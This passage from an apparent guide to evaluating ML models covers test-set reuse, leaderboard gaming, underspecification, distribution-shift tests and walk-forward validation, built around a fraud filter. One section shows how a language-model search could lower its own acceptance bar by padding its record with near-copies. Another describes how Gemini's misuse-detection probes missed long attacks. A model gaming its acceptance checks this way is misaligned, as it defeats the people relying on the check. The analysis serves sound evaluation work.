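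These are deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development comes close to them. But the reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet come mostly from leaderboards with a single score, so they are weak evidence about leaderboards with many scores. Reporting each region separately is much safer than letting engineers weight the regions freely. With a 2-point margin, the overall catch rate can produce at most 51 well-separated records, and four regional rates can produce at most 201. If engineers can weight many regions freely, the number of records can grow exponentially with the number of regions.

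Allouah and Duchi, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), point out that developers of language models also have commercial reasons to game the rankings. One way is selective submission, in which a developer tests several versions privately and publishes only the best result. Readers see one entry and can't correct for the others, so a leaderboard should publish or at least count every version it scores.

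### An acceptance bar that a search can lower

An automated search could correct itself as it goes, by raising its standard with every candidate. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tried this with language models that propose trading strategies, test them on past prices and revise them. The search accepts a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeds a bar, the benchmark from the deflated Sharpe ratio, which the system recalculates after every trial:

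$$B=\sqrt{V}\,K(N)$$

Here V is the variance of the scores so far and K(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

The weakness is that the search produces the scores that determine V. Suppose that it adds a strategy whose score equals the average so far. The sum of squared deviations stays the same while the number of trials goes up, so √V falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). K(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which rises by only 1/(2N ln N). The net relative change in the bar is therefore about

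$$-\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

which is negative once there are more than two trials. Thirty average strategies added to an existing 30 would lower the bar by about a fifth. A search could therefore get a mediocre strategy accepted by padding its record with near-copies of other mediocre strategies.

Gençay proposes two defences. One sets a minimum for the variance V in advance, based on earlier searches, and the other lets the bar rise but never fall. To test them, Gençay inserted 30 near-average trials into each of 12 recorded searches. The ordinary bar fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio and the bar with a minimum variance fell by 0.05, while the bar that could only rise, by design, didn't fall.

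Replacing N with the effective number of candidates would worsen the problem, because near-copies lower that number too. A Bonferroni threshold avoids this weakness because it depends only on the number of candidates and rises with each one added, but it doesn't correct for adaptive choices.

In the main experiment, 36 of the 37 searches with an acceptance bar certified no strategy, while all 16 searches without one reported a strategy. On later data, the 95% confidence interval for every chosen strategy included zero, with or without a bar, including the one certified strategy. In all but one search, the bar thus stopped the system from certifying a strategy with no demonstrated value.

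We don't know whether it would also reject good strategies, because Gençay didn't plant any real signal in the data. The intervals were also wide, typically 0.9 either side in annual Sharpe ratio, so some rejected strategies could have had a modest edge. There is little evidence that a language model would learn to pad its record. When the model was shown a bar that could fall, near-copies rose from 65% to 69% of its trials, but each group had only three searches. The falls of 0.18 in the bar came from a script, not from a model that had learned to pad its record.

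### A rule for the fraud filter's test set

The firm could use its 2,500 test frauds for a single test of a finished filter, or use them repeatedly to guide development. With one-bit feedback, 50 queries and seven improvements, the formula from Bertran and colleagues limits the error at the seventh improvement to 6.6 points. The firm would need about 27,600 frauds to lower that limit to 2 points. A reused set of 2,500 can therefore guide development, but it can't support a claim that the filter exceeds its floor by 2 points.

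The firm still needs an untouched set for the single release test. For the reused set, it can adopt these rules:

- Who may query: one person or service holds the labelled cases and runs every test. Engineers and automated agents submit filters and never see the cases. All teams share one allowance, because separate allowances would act like separate accounts on a leaderboard.
- What comes back: one bit, saying whether the filter beat the best so far by a margin fixed in advance. The margin applies to a single measure, such as the overall catch rate. Regional results stay hidden until the release test. If the engineers need them to find faults, they should get them from development data.
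- How many queries: the firm fixes the number of queries and improvements before the first test, using the formula and the error it can accept. Every scored version counts as a query, including each trial in an automated search.
- When to retire the set: as soon as either allowance runs out, anyone sees the cases or labels, or the payments become too old to represent those in the claim. The firm can then add the set to its development data and collect a new one.

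## Testing under conditions that differ from training

The firm's reused set and its untouched set both come from the four regions that supplied the training data, so neither can measure how the filter would do if the firm opened in a fifth. Two filters with the same score in those four regions may do very differently in the new one.

### Models that tie on the test set

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use.

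For example, suppose that nearly all frauds in the four regions have two signs, a new device (x₁) and an unusual delivery address (x₂). A filter could use the risk score

$$a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$$

If x₁ and x₂ always agree in the four regions, every value of a gives the same score there, and the value the filter learns may depend on the random numbers used at the start of training. If fraudsters in the fifth region use ordinary addresses, a filter with a low value of a will miss them.

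D'Amour and Heller describe an experiment with fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on the same data. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on standard ImageNet images was practically the same. On some tests that used corrupted copies of the images, such as blurred or pixelated ones, performance varied between classifiers by orders of magnitude more. A larger model first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only the seed of its final training stage changed.

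The same thing happened in medicine. Models for skin conditions had stable overall performance across seeds, but performance on particular skin types varied more than the standard test would suggest. In models that predict kidney injury, the seed affected how much they relied on signals from the hospital's operations instead of the patient's physiology.

A team can check for this by running its final training recipe with, say, ten random seeds and comparing the spread of scores under training conditions with the spread under changed conditions. If the firm's ten filters score within half a point of each other under training conditions but differ by up to 8 points under changed conditions, the scores under training conditions are a poor guide to which filter to release.

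Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variance to comparisons in medical imaging. It cites an earlier estimate that, even without the extra variance, 86% of papers on image classification had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming that one method outperformed another. If the standard error of a difference is 0.8 points and each method varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the full standard error is √(0.8² + 1² + 1²), or 1.6 points, which doubles the lead needed for a convincing claim. The firm's release test doesn't need the extra term because it concerns one frozen filter, but a firm that retrains every month does, because its claim covers future filters, whose seeds haven't been drawn.

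A training process can leave properties other than accuracy undetermined. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, examines risk models that violate clinicians' requirements. It also describes how to detect underspecification by comparing explanations of the predictions made by models from the same training process.

### Leaving out whole environments

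The most direct test is to train the model on some environments and score it on another. With few environments, engineers can rotate which one they leave out. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues), a large comparison of tests under distribution shift, uses this scheme for six collections of images. It also notes that training methods designed for unfamiliar environments have not substantially improved on ordinary training, so a model trained with one still needs the test.

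The firm trains four filters, each on three regions, and scores each one on the region it hasn't seen:

| Region left out | Frauds caught there |
|---|---|
| First | 78% |
| Second | 76% |
| Third | 75% |
| Fourth | 67% |

The average is 74%, but a fifth region could be much worse than average. If regions are like random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% lower limit for the next one is

$$\bar p-t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1R}=74.0-2.35\times4.8\times\sqrt{1.25}\approx61\%$$

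where R is the number of regions, s is the standard deviation of their results and t comes from Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. Collecting more frauds in the same four regions would hardly raise this limit, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four regions. Even ten regions with the same spread would raise it only to about 65%, since regions really do differ. The calculation also treats the four results as independent, although the filters share much of their training data.

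The rotation tests the training method rather than a particular filter. The firm will release a filter trained on all four regions, and nobody has tested that filter on an unfamiliar region. The additional training data will probably help, but because of underspecification, the filter could also have learned to rely on different patterns from the four filters the engineers tested.

### Stress tests from named changes

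Engineers can often list the changes they expect and imitate them. ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted images in the experiment with fifty seeds, applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to 50,000 images. A list for the fraud filter might be:

| Change to the test payments | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Delete the device identifier | Still catches at least 75% of frauds |
| Express the amount in another currency | Same decision on at least 99% of payments |
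| Add one failed login | Risk score never falls |
| Double the weight of frauds at small merchants | Still catches at least 75% of frauds |

These tests reuse the old labels, so they assume that those labels are still correct after the inputs change. Deleting a device identifier doesn't make a legitimate payment fraudulent, but multiplying the amount by 100 could make its label doubtful.

Stress tests are also precise, because the engineers score the same frauds before and after the change. Suppose deleting the identifier lowers the catch rate from 80% to 76%. Of all the frauds, the filter catches 5% only before the deletion and 1% only after it. With 2,500 frauds, the standard error of the change is about 0.5 points, so the 4-point drop is far too large to be noise.

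A filter can pass every test on the list and still fail because of a change that nobody thought of. A simulated change may also be easier to handle than a real one. For example, payments that really lack a device identifier may come from older phones, whose owners also shop differently. Deleting the identifier from other people's payments wouldn't reproduce that difference.

### The smallest change that causes a set loss

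Instead of naming a change, a team can name a loss and look for the smallest change to the data that causes it. A model that needs a larger change is more stable. Blanchet and colleagues allow two kinds of change. They can move a case by altering its features, and they can reweight it so that it counts for more or less. Their measure is

$$\mathfrak R(\beta,r)=\inf_{\mathbb Q}\;\mathbb M_c(\mathbb Q,\hat{\mathbb P})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\mathbb Q}[W\,\ell(\beta,Z)]\ge r$$

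Here β is the model, Z a case, W its weight and ℓ the loss. P̂ is the original data, with every weight equal to 1, and Q is the altered data, whose average loss must reach r. The distance M_c is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other while keeping the average weight at 1. The cost of changing a case from ẑ with weight ŵ to z with weight w is

$$c=\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z)+\theta_2\,\big(\phi(w)-\phi(\hat w)\big)_+$$

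The distance d is the squared change in the features, and it is infinite if the label changes. One choice for φ is w ln w − w + 1, which is zero at a weight of 1 and positive everywhere else. The parameter θ₁ sets the penalty for moving and θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting. Making either one infinite rules out that kind of change.

Suppose filters A and B each miss four of the same 20 frauds, and we want to know how much the data must change before they miss 25%. With the features measured in standard deviations, filter A has one caught fraud 0.1 units from its cut-off, while filter B's nearest is 0.5 units away. All the other caught frauds are at least one unit away, and both prices are 0.4.

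If frauds can only be moved, the smallest change pushes the nearest caught fraud across the cut-off. The size of this change is 0.4 × 0.1²/20 = 0.0002 for filter A and 0.4 × 0.5²/20 = 0.005 for filter B. If frauds can only be reweighted, each missed fraud gets a weight of 1.25 and each caught fraud gets 0.9375, and the size of the change is 0.00295 for either filter.

| Changes allowed | Cost for A | Cost for B |
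|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0.0002 | 0.0050 |
| Reweighting only | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |

Filter A is much more fragile than the other filter, but reweighting alone can't show this. If the loss only counts hits and misses, the smallest reweighting that raises it to a set threshold depends only on the error rate, so it adds nothing to the ordinary test score. A team that wants to test only for reweighting should use a graded loss or reweight whole groups, such as regions.

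Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the two limits with 200 invented points in two classes, using their method to raise the average loss from 0.1 to 0.5. If the method can only reweight points, it concentrates weight on a few near the boundary. If it can only move points, it shifts many of them a long way. When it can do both, the changes are more moderate and look more realistic.

They also compared neural networks that predict income from Californian census data. Adversarial training made the networks more stable when the measure put a small penalty on moving data points, and a method that emphasises high-loss cases did better when the measure put a small penalty on reweighting them. In a variant of the measure that moves one feature at a time, the racial category "American Indian" was one of the most sensitive features. The network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the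 racial group with the worst results. Adversarial training on that one feature raised the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features did.

The result measures the size of a change in the data but not its probability, so it is better suited to comparing models than to setting a pass mark. It depends on how the team scales the features and weights different changes. The method also never changes a case's label. If fraudsters start using a kind of payment that is always honest today, the method can represent that only by altering a known fraud until it looks like one of those payments.

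### Splitting a drop into two causes

Once the firm has some labelled cases from the fifth region, it can find out why performance changed there. The two-term formula from Singh and colleagues separates a change in the mix of inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Suppose that the firm runs the filter in the fifth region without letting it block anything, and checks how many of the flagged payments are honest:

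| Flagged payments | Share of flags, old regions | Honest, old regions | Share of flags, fifth region | Honest, fifth region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 70% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| In shops | 30% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 100% | 26% |

With the new mix and the old rates, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20% of flags would be false. So 4 of the 10 extra points come from the mix and 6 from the changed rates. If the firm changed the rates first, the split would be 4.8 and 5.2 points. Either order is valid, but the firm should choose one in advance and keep to it.

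The split needs labels from the new environment and cases of every kind in both the old and new environments. If shoppers in the fifth region use a payment method that doesn't exist elsewhere, the split has no old rate to apply to it. Broad categories can also mislead. If the firm's online flags in the fifth region come from different kinds of shop than elsewhere, the formula counts that as a change in the relation, although the cause is a change in the mix of shops within the online category.

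The same split is less useful for the catch rate. A frozen filter makes the same decision about the same inputs everywhere, so if the firm describes the inputs in full, a lower catch rate must come from a different mix of frauds.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out environments | Labelled cases from several environments | The next environment resembles those tested |
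| Named changes | A list of changes and a way to imitate them | The list is good enough and the labels stay correct |
| Smallest harmful change | A scale for the features and a price for each kind of change | Cheap changes are the ones to worry about |
| Splitting a drop | Labelled cases from the new environment | Both environments contain every kind of case |

### Does a good score carry over?

All this work would be less necessary if the best model at home were also the best elsewhere. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that across many models and kinds of shift, it usually is. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state the pattern as

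$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy at home})-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy elsewhere})\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every model, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal function. After this transformation the models lie close to a straight line, which gives the pattern its name, "accuracy on the line".

Accuracy can drop a lot under new conditions even when the models fall exactly on a line. With a = 1.5 and ε = 0, a model with 80% accuracy under the training conditions has 71% under the new ones, and a model with 90% has 80%. The models keep their ranking while losing accuracy, much as they did on the new ImageNet test set. Estimating the slope also requires labelled data for the shift in question.

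Researchers often took the pattern to mean that models seldom rely on spurious correlations, which are clues that improve accuracy under training conditions but reduce it under other conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues show that average accuracy across shifted cases can hide this reliance. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each of several benchmarks, recorded which shifted cases each model got right, and searched for a subset of those cases on which models that were more accurate under training conditions tended to be less accurate. They then checked the subset on models not used in the search.

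For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital was 0.86 over all the new hospital's images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 of them (77%). The table gives the largest subset found for each benchmark with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Benchmark | Shifted cases | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
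| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in a new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Animals at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The trend can reverse on 77% of cases and still be strongly positive overall. For example, if one model is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of cases and 20 points more accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 3 points higher.

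A search through so many subsets would find some reversals by luck, so the reversals need checking. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified cases had a correlation near zero, so the reversed subsets aren't just hard or mislabelled images. When Salaudeen and colleagues searched with some families of networks and checked with others, the reversal for chest X-rays weakened but remained. All of these checks use new models on the same cases, so they don't show that the subset would reappear among next year's patients.

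It is also hard to say who is in these subsets. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images were positive for a category of lung-lining disease, compared with 61% of all the shifted images, a real difference but far too small to identify the affected patients. General models that match images to text, used without training on these tasks, had positive correlations of 0.62 or more even on the reversed subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to those models.

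The linear pattern therefore seems reasonable to use for choosing which candidates to test first, but not for skipping the test. The firm can check its own data for reversals, because its log holds every candidate's result on every fraud. For each region and type of merchant, it can plot the 100 filters' scores on that group against their overall scores. If the line slopes downwards for small merchants, choosing the filter with the best overall score will tend to give them worse results.

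### Predicting the drop without labels

Labels from a new environment are slow and expensive, while unlabelled cases are often plentiful. Several methods try to predict performance from these alone. One of them, average thresholded confidence, works like this:

1. On labelled data from home, measure the model's accuracy, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed.
3. In the new environment, count the share of cases above that level, and use it as the predicted accuracy.

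Another method measures how often different models agree about the new cases. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' true accuracy and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Dataset | Shift | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods out of 10 |
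|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection of images | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Worst demographic subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Worst demographic subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods for predicting accuracy did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most, but many failed on natural shifts. They did worst on subgroups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being female in the training data, so models tend to misclassify blond men with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence then wrongly predicts high accuracy for blond men.

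Any method that sees only the payments must give the same prediction for two regions with identical payments, even if different payments are fraudulent in each. Yu and colleagues suggest that nearly all the methods succeeded on one collection with changed backgrounds because the inputs had changed much more than their relation to the labels.

Even a rank correlation of 0.95 shows only that a method can order the models, not that the best one catches 75% of frauds. The firm could delay opening in the fifth region because of a predicted drop, but a favourable prediction shouldn't replace a labelled test.

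### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how one kind of shift made probes fail and how the researchers fixed the problem. Google DeepMind wanted to flag requests for help with cyberattacks sent to its language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, using little extra compute. Probes suit this because they read activations the model has already computed. Users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens, but training probes on such long inputs takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs.

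The test was designed to differ from training. No prompt appeared in more than one column of the table below, and some kinds of prompt appeared only in the test.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short, harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmless or not | yes | no | yes |
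| Long prompts, harmless or not | no | no | yes |

The everyday requests in the test were all about coding, and none of those used for validation were. The researchers made the long prompts by attaching whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

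They set each probe's cut-off on the validation data, counting a false alarm on an everyday request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The overall error in the next table uses similar weights and also covers kinds of prompt not listed above.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
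| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The attention probe missed about 10% of short attacks and nearly 90% of long ones. Its overall error was still only 3.53%, because missed long attacks carry little weight in the average.

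Averaging explains the failure. A linear probe scores each token and takes the mean, so a short attack hardly changes the mean over 900,000 tokens. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must still add up to 1. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens and each gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack then receives 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 500 tokens, but less than 1% in a prompt of 900,000.

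Using the highest token score instead of an average prevents this dilution, but it can cause false alarms, because the highest of 900,000 scores is likely to be high by chance. One probe that did this caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts. The probe chosen for further tests averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

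Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. Another option was to use a probe and pass only its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

The fix for long inputs helped less with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The attention probe missed 35.9% of these attacks, and the chosen probe still missed 26.3%, even though the training data included such conversations. Performance therefore needs to be scored separately for each kind of shift.

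The researchers also trained every type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. This lowered the test error by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. For comparison, the best type of probe had an error of 0.025 and the simple linear probe 0.064. Often another seed would have done much better on the test, but the researchers couldn't identify it from the validation data. This is another example of underspecification, and it makes choosing the seed by its test score tempting.

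### Choosing a model by its shifted score

If a team uses the shifted test to choose among candidates, the test becomes development data. Suppose the firm has 400 labelled frauds from the fifth region and 100 independent filters, each with a true catch rate of 70% there. Each filter's measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the best of the 100 will score about 76% on average and appear to clear the 75% floor. Selection bias tends to be worse on shifted tests than on ordinary ones, because cases from new conditions are usually scarce.

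The Gemini researchers ran into a related problem with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the winners improved less on the test than their validation scores had suggested. The researchers think the large early gains came partly from lucky random seeds. They had also seen the attention probe fail on long prompts before they proposed designs to fix the failure. The chosen probe's 3.0% may therefore be slightly too low, but selection can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 3%.

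A team that wants to improve performance under changed conditions needs two shifted sets, one for development and one for a single final test. To test on new regions, it must keep a whole region out of both training and model selection. This is a substantial loss for the firm, which has only four regions. It can release a filter that never learned from the fourth region, or retrain on all four and release a filter whose shifted score was measured on the earlier version. If the firm expects to enter more regions, it can freeze a filter beforehand and use the first labelled frauds from each new region as the final test.

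### Searching for the worst condition

A program can search for the condition that does the most damage, instead of testing a fixed list. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) did this for congestion control, the rules by which computers decide how fast to send data over a network. It tested existing network software, mostly in the Linux operating system, and not learned components, but the same method can be used to test them.

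Their program varies the speed and delay of an emulated network over time, within set limits, and looks for conditions in which the target does badly. A search for poor performance alone would simply choose a network that carries no data. They therefore score each condition by how far the target falls behind a reference, such as another set of rules:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{reference}-\text{target}}{\max(\text{reference},\text{target})}$$

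The firm should do the same with its incumbent filter, or the search will just collect frauds that no filter could catch.

The search found harmful conditions in 448 of 544 comparisons between sets of rules, and exposed a previously unnoticed bug in Linux. But the scores were too high. Small timing differences make each run of the emulator a little different, so the condition with the highest score tends to be one whose score was inflated by chance. When Ahmed and colleagues retested such conditions, the average score was significantly lower.

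The worst score across many conditions tends to be too low by chance, just as the best score among many candidates tends to be too high. Suppose the firm scores its filter under 200 conditions, each with its own 500 frauds, and the true catch rate is 77% in all of them. The worst result will be about 72% on average. The firm might then reject a good filter, or spend months fixing a weakness that doesn't exist.

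Ahmed and colleagues reserve the last 10% of the search time for checking. They take the 25 conditions with the highest scores, run each one again and discard the half with the lowest averages. They repeat this until no more than five remain, then spend the rest of the time on those. This stage raised the final scores by 26% compared with taking the highest-scoring condition without rechecking, because it found conditions that really were worse. Choosing the condition with the highest average can still overstate its score, so they run that condition once more, independently, before reporting the score.

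This last run gives a fair estimate of the damage under one condition, but a longer search or wider limits might find a worse one. For the fraud filter, the engineers could search on one month's payments and retest the worst conditions on another month's. If a weakness shows up again in the retest, they should repair it. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the filter is safe.

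## Testing on later data when conditions drift

Stress tests depend on changes that engineers think of or search for. The firm's records also contain changes that really happened. Because every payment has a date, the engineers can keep the payments in order and measure how quickly a filter goes out of date. Shuffling the payments loses that information and usually makes the filter's score too high.

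### Why shuffled data flatters a filter

In ten-fold cross-validation, engineers shuffle the cases into ten parts and hold out each part in turn. Suppose again that frauds come in attacks of five similar payments. If one payment from an attack is in the test part, the chance that the other four are there too is about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. So the filter has almost always trained on at least one other payment from the same attack. In use, it will have to classify the first payments of a new attack without having trained on any payment from that attack.

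Shuffling also lets the filter train on payments made after the ones it is tested on. For example, it can train on June's payments and then score well on May's, although in May nobody knew what June's frauds would look like.

### The walk-forward procedure

A walk-forward test imitates what the firm would have done if it had built the filter in the past:

1. Sort the payments by date.
2. Fit a filter on an initial window, such as one year. Choose the features, the settings and the cut-off from this window alone.
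3. Skip a gap long enough for the training labels to become final.
4. Score the filter on the next quarter and save its result on every case.
5. Move forward by one quarter and fit again. An expanding window keeps all the old data, while a rolling window drops the oldest quarter.
6. Keep scoring the earlier filters as well, so that each has results at several ages.

With two years of payments, the schedule might be:

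| Round | Rolling window | Expanding window | Gap | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to December | January to December | January, February | March to May |
| 2 | April to March | January to March of the next year | April, May | June to August |
| 3 | July to June | January to June of the next year | July, August | September to November |

The gap is there because labels look ahead. Suppose the firm counts a payment as fraudulent if somebody reports it within 60 days. The label of a payment made on 28 February depends on reports up to late April. If the engineers train on February's payments and test on March's, their training labels contain information that the firm would not have had on 1 March. When a label depends on events up to h days after the case, a training case from day s is safe only if

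$$s+h<t_0$$

where t₀ is the first day of the test. The problem is worse in trading, where a label is often the return over the next 20 days. The labels of two neighbouring days then share 19 of their 20 days, so without a gap the last training case nearly gives away the answer to the first test case.

Features can also leak information from the future. If the firm revised a merchant's risk rating in August, the engineers must not attach the new rating to a payment from May. They need to store the date each value became available as well as the date of the payment.

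Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, found that even choosing which date to use for each app is difficult. An Android app has a creation date, which its author can change, a date of publication in an app store, and dates on which outside archives first received it. For malicious apps in 2023, the dates from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, matched publication on Google Play no better than random dates did. Sorting apps by those dates therefore doesn't reproduce the order in which users encountered them.

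During the test, the engineers should refit the filter as often as the firm plans to refit it in use. If they refit it every month but the firm refits it once a year, they will be testing a more recently fitted filter than the one customers will get.

### Performance against age

Scoring the earlier filters lets the engineers separate two effects that a single filter mixes up. Suppose the three rounds give these catch rates:

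| Training data up to | March to May | June to August | September to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 80% | 78% | 73% |
| March | | 80% | 75% |
| June | | | 77% |

The oldest filter's catch rate fell 5 points between summer and autumn. About 3 of those points came from a harder season, since even the newest filter caught only 77% in autumn, while the newest filters in the two earlier periods caught 80%. The rest came from ageing. Within any one column, the catch rate falls 2 points with each extra quarter of age. That figure can guide how often to refit, but no refit schedule would have prevented the seasonal loss.

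Each of these rates has sampling error, and a trend is harder to measure than an average. If the winner's 77.0% came from monthly rates of 78%, 77% and 76%, and the decline continued at the same pace, the next quarter's average would be 74%, below the firm's floor. But with about 833 frauds a month, the standard error of the slope is about 1 point per month, so three months of data are too few to distinguish that decline from no decline.

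### Testing for a breakdown

The winner caught 80.0% of frauds on fresh data from the fitting period and 77.0% later. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, give a way to test whether such a drop is more than noise. They say that a forecasting model has broken down if its losses on later data are significantly worse than its losses in the period used to fit it. For one frozen filter, let L̄₀ be the average loss over m weeks of the fitting period and L̄₁ the average over n later weeks. The statistic is

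$$z=\frac{\bar L_1-\bar L_0}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n}}$$

If the weeks were independent, σ̂ would simply be the standard deviation of the weekly losses. Neighbouring weeks are often alike, however, because an attack that begins in one week continues into the next. A standard estimate that allows for this is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(1-\frac{j}{q+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j$$

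Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the weekly losses, γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between losses j weeks apart, and q is the longest lag the engineers include.

A model's losses on its training cases are too low, so comparing later losses with them would make almost any model appear to break down. The firm avoids this by taking L̄₀ from cases that the filter didn't train on. The filter's loss is the share of frauds it misses, which rose from 20% to 23%. Suppose each period has 13 weeks and 2,500 frauds, and the weekly miss rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Suppose also that the miss rate's correlation is 0.4 between neighbouring weeks and 0.2 between weeks two apart. With q = 2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2(⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.2), or about 1.67.

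| Assumption | Standard error of the drop, points | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frauds independent | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.005 |
| Weeks vary, but independently | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Neighbouring weeks alike | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.07 |

When the test accounts for the links between frauds, the evidence of a breakdown falls short of the usual 5% significance level. An engineer who ignored those links would report strong evidence.

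Passing the breakdown test doesn't make the filter safe to release, because accepting "no significant breakdown" is the no-harm rule again. With the same allowance for dependence, the lower bound on the later catch rate is 77.0 − 1.645 × 1.43, or about 74.6%. The engineers have therefore shown neither that the filter has declined nor that its catch rate is still above 75%. The breakdown test is more useful for deciding whether to look for a cause than for approving a release.

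A significant result doesn't identify that cause either. Giacomini and Rossi found that forecasts of American inflation broke down, and linked this to changes in inflation's volatility and in Federal Reserve policy. A model can break down because the relationships it learned have changed or because the outcome has become harder to predict. The firm can check whether the incumbent still catches 80% of the later frauds. If it does, fraud hasn't become harder for every filter to catch, and the new filter's patterns are probably out of date.

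### How far back to look

The firm faces the same trade-off whenever it chooses a window of data, whether to fit a filter or to estimate how well it works now. Lengthening the window reduces sampling noise but brings in older, less relevant data. Suppose the firm has 833 frauds a month and estimates a filter's current catch rate by averaging it over the last k months. If the rate falls steadily, that average is too high by (k − 1)/2 times the monthly fall. The table combines this bias with the sampling error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

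| Window | Noise, points | Total error if the rate falls 1 point a month | Total error if it falls 0.1 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.7 |

The best of these windows is two months when drift is fast and six months when it is slow, but the firm doesn't know in advance how fast conditions will drift.

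Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a method that chooses the window from the data. For every window k, it calculates the average loss μ̂ₖ and a margin for noise ψ̂ₖ. It then estimates staleness by comparing the window with every shorter one:

$$\hat\phi_k=\max_{i\le k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i|-(\hat\psi_k+\hat\psi_i)\Big)_+$$

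The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so a difference between two windows matters only if noise can't explain it. The method picks the window with the smallest φ̂ₖ + ψ̂ₖ.

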